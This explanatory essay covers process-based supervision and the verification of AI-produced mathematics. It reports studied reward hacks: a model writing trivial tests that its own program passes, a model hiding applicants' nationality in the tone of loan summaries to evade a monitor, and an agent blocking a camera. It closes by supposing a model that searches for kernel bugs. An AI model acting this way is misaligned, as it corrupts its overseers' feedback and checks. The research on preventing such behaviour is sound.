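Using separate conversations lowered accuracy by about four points compared with an ordinary trace, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. Most of the increase in the third column also appeared in a single conversation, so it came from the question-and-answer format. The model became more resistant to the user's suggestion only with separate conversations, and subquestions in a single conversation made it less resistant. The remaining loss of 9.2 points is not surprising, because the suggestion could still affect which subquestions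 the model asked and how it combined the answers.

Ought's later experiments concerned research papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) repeatedly found the failing step and divided or rewrote it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers. The comparison was with simpler systems of the time, and the gains came mostly from helping the model use long documents, which newer models may handle better without such help. The developers could also see the correct answers, so final results guided the design even though nobody trained the modules on those results.

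### The pull of end-to-end training

Ought accepts that training the whole system on its final results will usually produce better results, at least on any single measure of success, but adds that such training erodes the intended meaning of each module's output. Suppose a company trains every module of the iron review on readers' ratings of the final answer. The module that checks for bias is then rewarded for passing papers that lead to popular answers, so a rating of "low risk of bias" comes to mean partly that readers will like the answer the paper supports.

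Ought's example of this is MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game changes after each move. But training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to win games, so this network may not represent the game in a way a person would recognise. Ought also concedes that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and did much better.

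Ought's first answer is that a modular system could protect its own structure. One module would propose changes, and another would reject any change that left a part without a clear role of its own. Ought admits that this safeguard is weaker than the pressure to train on results. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why a company would include such a rule when it could earn more by training on results. The commenter thought modular systems had a better chance if general-purpose parts were cheaper to reuse across many products.

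The other answer is more persuasive. If early advanced systems cause trouble, people may want process-based systems for high-stakes work, but they can switch only if someone already knows how to build them. That is a good reason to do the research, but it gives developers little reason to use such systems before trouble occurs. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless the tools for building modular systems improved. DeepSeek successfully trained R1-Zero on final results, which fits that prediction for tasks with checkable answers.

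### Rewarding actions before their results are known

Modules limit the information a step can use, but not the behaviour that later rewards might encourage. Uesato and colleagues, who ran the grade-school experiment, also made an argument about tampering, which means corrupting the feedback used in training. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations could get more reward by gradually changing the user's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its own merits, the assistant may still change their tastes, but the higher ratings that follow aren't credited to the actions that caused the change, so training creates no incentive for those actions. A developer could also penalise tampering directly, but that works only when someone notices it.

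Uesato, Kumar and colleagues had put part of this argument in mathematical form in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval. Suppose the agent can either do useful work or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score comes back. The overseer scores the work 1 and the button press 0. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, work receives 1 and pressing the button receives 10. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action it asks about. Work then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so training favours work.

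The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. If pressing a button raised only the score for pressing it, the agent would still learn to press it. The method avoided tampering in a simulated 3D world where standard reinforcement learning did not.

### MONA's reward rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

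rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at the current step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but each step earns credit only if the overseer can see its value at the time.

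Even when every step is rewarded, ordinary training can encourage a model to make later steps easier, because it adds up the rewards. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for correct tests, however easy, and up to 1 point for the share of its own tests that the program passes. If the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones, easy tests lead to a total of 2 points and thorough tests to 1.6, so ordinary training rewards choosing easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step without counting the program's later score, so both sets of tests earn 1 point. This removes the incentive to avoid thorough tests but doesn't create an incentive to write them.

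### Easy tests and coded loan summaries

The first experiment closely followed this example, using the small commercial model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It earned less reward in training than the ordinarily trained model, but did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.

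The second experiment shows a risk of modular systems. A model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while the applicant's finances gave the right decision only 70% of the time. Each decision earned +1 if right and −1 if wrong, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

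With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never incurred the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. The summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, many decisions became wrong. The decision step received only its stated input, but that input contained a hidden message. MONA's score stayed close to 0.4, and swapping nationalities barely changed it.

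Farquhar and colleagues present this as a model learning to encode its reasoning to evade a monitor, but the reward for correct decisions seems to have produced the hidden message, which the monitor merely failed to catch. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

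MONA lost its advantage when approval depended on results. In another version, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The model again learned to slant its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy. A well-informed forecaster could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market who estimated the value of each summary might notice the hidden message, correctly expect a high score and so reward the scheme.

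### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple grid world with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earns a point, and a camera is meant to end the task after the first. An agent can earn a second point by using a box to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data released with *MONA*, the agent with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop.

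This approval was unusually good, because the researchers calculated it from an agent that already behaved perfectly. Moderate errors were tolerable, but with large ones the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, which made it more likely to block the camera. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate. The best agent in his tests never blocked the camera, but it pushed a single box into the hole, as intended, only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. One of the two models behind his estimate also learned to predict cheating from examples, so his tests don't show what happens when the overseer doesn't know what cheating looks like.

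### The price of approval in advance

MONA usually reduces performance somewhat, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have marked it down. MONA would have had no benefit in Go, because Go has a perfect measure of success. It makes more sense where success is hard to measure and nobody can tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one.

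The agent can still surpass its overseer. If approval accurately estimates how well the overseer would do by taking over after each action, an agent that always picks the highest-rated action does at least as well as the overseer. It may do better because it never picks a lower-rated action by mistake. But Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them.

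MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, such as by writing a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests. It also doesn't stop a model from misleading the person who approves its steps. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge. An agent might also carry out the first part of a longer scheme without planning to, because that part happens to earn approval. MONA removes the reward for planning such schemes but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen.

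### Approving a step without knowing the reason for it

A developer could use both methods in the iron review. The module that judges papers would receive one paper at a time, and the overseer would approve sound verdicts whether or not readers liked the final answer. Suppose the module rejects a paper, stating correctly that the trial was not randomised, and the overseer approves. The other 39 papers could not have influenced the verdict because the module received each paper separately, and the module was not rewarded for pleasing readers because approval was given in advance.

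The module may still have rejected the paper for reporting harm from iron, which contradicts most of the module's training data on the subject. A correct objection would hide that reason, much as a valid argument can hide the effect of a planted hint. To test for it, the overseer could reverse the paper's conclusion, leave its methods unchanged and see whether the verdict changes.

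## Complete verification in mathematics: a counterexample and machine-checked proofs

The reason behind a verdict matters in the iron review because nobody can check the verdict completely. In mathematics, people can sometimes check a result completely, and a result that passes is correct however the model arrived at it.

### A map with no way back

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps made of polynomials. Such a map might turn three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others, using only addition and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from the outputs' rates of change, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. Wherever it isn't zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that inputs very close together never share an output. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible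 as a whole, and another polynomial map undoes it.

Other kinds of map can be reversible locally but not as a whole. Seen from above, each small patch of a spiral car-park ramp covers its own piece of ground, yet a car on one level can be directly above a car on another. The conjecture is, in effect, that polynomial maps can't behave like this.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced one that does. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used the model Claude Fable 5. The map turns *x*, *y* and *z* into

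*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The first of two things an overseer has to check is that the determinant is the same everywhere. Near the origin the three outputs are close to *z*, *y* and 2*x*, so the determinant there is −2. A computer algebra program can expand the full determinant and confirm that all the other terms cancel.

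The second is that different inputs share an output. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle point, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, so

*u* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*v* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points at once, so there is no inverse and the conjecture is false.

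None of this requires knowing what Fable wrote or computed. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the map with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. But the check works only because the model supplied the map. If Fable had only answered "no" when asked whether the conjecture was true, it would also have been right, but nobody could have distinguished its answer from a guess.

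### What Tao could reconstruct

Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. He found the counterexample extremely quick to check but thought the map, presented in this form, looked like "a massive miracle". Its determinant could have had degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients that all had to vanish, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao gives these numbers as 1,299, an arithmetic slip, and 120, which counts one polynomial instead of three. Neither error affects his conclusion that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

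He then worked out a more natural way to reach it. Take a linear polynomial in two variables, multiply it by a quadratic one, and treat the multiplication as a map from the factors to their product, a cubic. A typical cubic splits in three ways:

*s*³ − *st*² = *s*(*s*² − *t*²) = (*s* − *t*)(*s*² + *st*) = (*s* + *t*)(*s*² − *st*)

Three inputs therefore have the same output, but the map is locally reversible as long as the linear and quadratic factors share no root. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Tao also needed a rule to fix the size of each factor, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

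The factors have five coefficients and the cubic has four. The rule about size removes one dimension from the inputs, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes one from both the inputs and the outputs, which leaves three on each side. The permitted inputs still form a curved region inside five-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about flat three-dimensional space. With a good choice of the fixed coefficient, polynomials can convert each space into the other. Tao verified this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The resulting map is essentially Fable's.

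Other mathematicians found other explanations. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) starts from Speyer's account, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and extends it to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) reaches a counterexample by elementary methods. These explanations are more useful to mathematicians than the formula alone because they lead to new examples. But they are poor evidence of how Fable found the map, since several routes lead to a counterexample and Fable may have used none of these.

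### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems can't be checked as easily as a counterexample. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. The claim covers infinitely many numbers, so testing individual numbers can't confirm it, and a checker has to go through the proof.

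A computer can do this if the proof is written in the language Lean. Here is a very small example:

```
theorem plus_one (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a = b) (h₂ : b = c) : a + 1 = c + 1 := by
  rw [h₁]
  rw [h₂]
```

The first line is the statement that, for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* = *b* (an assumption labelled h₁) and *b* = *c* (h₂), then *a* + 1 = *c* + 1. The other two lines are the proof. The first command, "rewrite using h₁", replaces *a* with *b*, which leaves *b* + 1 = *c* + 1 to prove. The second replaces *b* with *c*, which makes the two sides identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the commands were in the opposite order, Lean would stop at the first one because *a* + 1 = *c* + 1 contains no *b* to replace.

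These commands only construct a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in it. Lean's website also has examples in which a single command, `grind`, finds the steps, and the kernel checks those too. Unlike a process reward model (PRM), the kernel applies fixed rules, so a wrong step can get through only if the kernel has a bug.

A bug in a proof-checking kernel can let a false theorem through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. The remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, one of the new kernels has a mathematical proof of its own consistency. Claude models wrote both the kernel and that proof under Breitner's supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof,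 so the two kernels aren't entirely independent, but a bug would have to affect both to let a false theorem through. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used the new kernel to check it.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

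```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, any theorem about all natural numbers less than zero is true because there are no such numbers, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

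A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but Anthropic's Lean proof of it has 13 million lines, and Xena's writer needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to check it. The statement about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library.

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it, and an AI system wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement. Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof had succeeded. That is reasonable up to a point, since many mistakes in the list would make the theorem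 false and so impossible to prove. But the proof could still succeed if a mistake made the theorem easier.

A proof can also depend on an unnoticed axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in one file, and the model's proof goes in another. According to Reservoir, Lean's catalogue of software packages, a successful check means that the proof establishes that exact statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's checks. The person who writes the first file must still state the theorem correctly.

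### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

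None of the three had Lean code. This alone is weak evidence for Lean, because all three failed through a single error and more than half of the papers had no code. A better argument is that Lean's kernel would not have accepted a complete formal version of a proof broken by a wrong sign.

However, the code doesn't always cover the main result. According to Xena, 290 results have Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered every main result. As of mid-November, many of the papers' formal statements had not been systematically compared with the written ones, though Xena's writer had no reason to expect failures.

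The proof in the paper can differ from the proof in the code even when both state the same theorem. The kernel checks only the code, so the paper could contain a wrong step that the code avoids. The theorem would still be true, but anyone who learned the argument from the paper would learn the mistake. Such a mistake would be a trace error like those in the grade-school experiments, except that here the code contains a sound proof.

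### Models that grade prose

For papers without code, someone has to read the argument, and developers would like models to do it. Grading a proof is harder than checking a numerical answer because there may be no final answer to check against. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a model grading in a single pass gave too many points to very weak and partly correct proofs, and that it did better when it graded in several steps and compared the proofs with reference solutions. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found it a reasonable proxy for experts but still relied on experts for their main results.

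*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports how often newer models agree with expert graders. Grayzel used 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad-style problems that experts had marked out of 7, and counted 6 or more as a pass. Each model also received a correct solution. On a sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts' pass or fail 85.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%, and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B 87.5%. Failing every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time.

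On the full set he tested only three cheap models, separately and together. His figures imply these rates:

| Grader | Good proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 16% | 26% |
| All three must pass it | 78% | 7% | 15% |

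About a third of these proofs were good. With open problems the proportion may be much lower, which would make the last column much worse. If 50 of 1,000 attempts were right and the other error rates stayed the same, the strictest rule would pass about 65 bad proofs and only 39 good ones. Open problems also have no known solution to give the grader. Grayzel cautions that agreement with human graders is not verification.

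Finer judgements are harder still. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to Olympiad problems, and two experts marked each solution out of 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. On a measure that penalises large differences most, none of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. *GTBench* (2026) found moderate to substantial agreement between a model and experts on proofs in graph theory, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.64. In one topic, the experts attributed failures to invented claims, while the model attributed the same failures to a wrong method, which suggests that the model had trouble noticing subtle errors in definitions.

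These errors are a good reason to prefer Lean where someone can write the formal version, but less of a reason to distrust models as assistants. Human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked proofs using a model's summary of possible problems, and said it made them faster and more accurate.

### Certified steps, unknown search

A proof is both the model's final output and a list of steps, each of which Lean can certify. The steps show how the theorem follows from the assumptions, but they need not record how the model found the proof. The search might have included hundreds of failed attempts, a lucky guess or an idea from somebody else's paper, none of which need appear in the finished proof. A developer who rewards a model for proofs that Lean accepts is therefore still applying outcome supervision to the search.

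OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces". For nearly all of the results, outsiders can see the proof but know almost nothing about how the model found it.

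A mathematician can rely on a theorem without knowing how its proof was found, as long as the proof is certified and the statement is the right one. Judging how capable the model is also requires knowing how many problems it was given. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them, a figure that nobody could work out from the proofs alone.

A proof also can't settle questions of credit. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate and an account of the reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The same month, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that mathematicians wanted the company to meet the academic standards that apply to them. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility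 for the correctness of its results and was meeting those standards. Lean can support the claim about correctness, but it can't check whether a paper cites the work it builds on.

Motive matters when an overseer has to decide what else to let a model do. Some Lean users worried that a model might look for a bug in the kernel instead of proving a difficult theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. But suppose two models submit the same certified proof, and one spent its first hour looking for such a bug and turned to the mathematics only after finding none. Mathematicians could safely use the proof from either model, but someone deciding which model to trust with a company's servers would want to know about the search for a bug. They would have to look for evidence of it in the reasoning trace or in a record of the model's actions.
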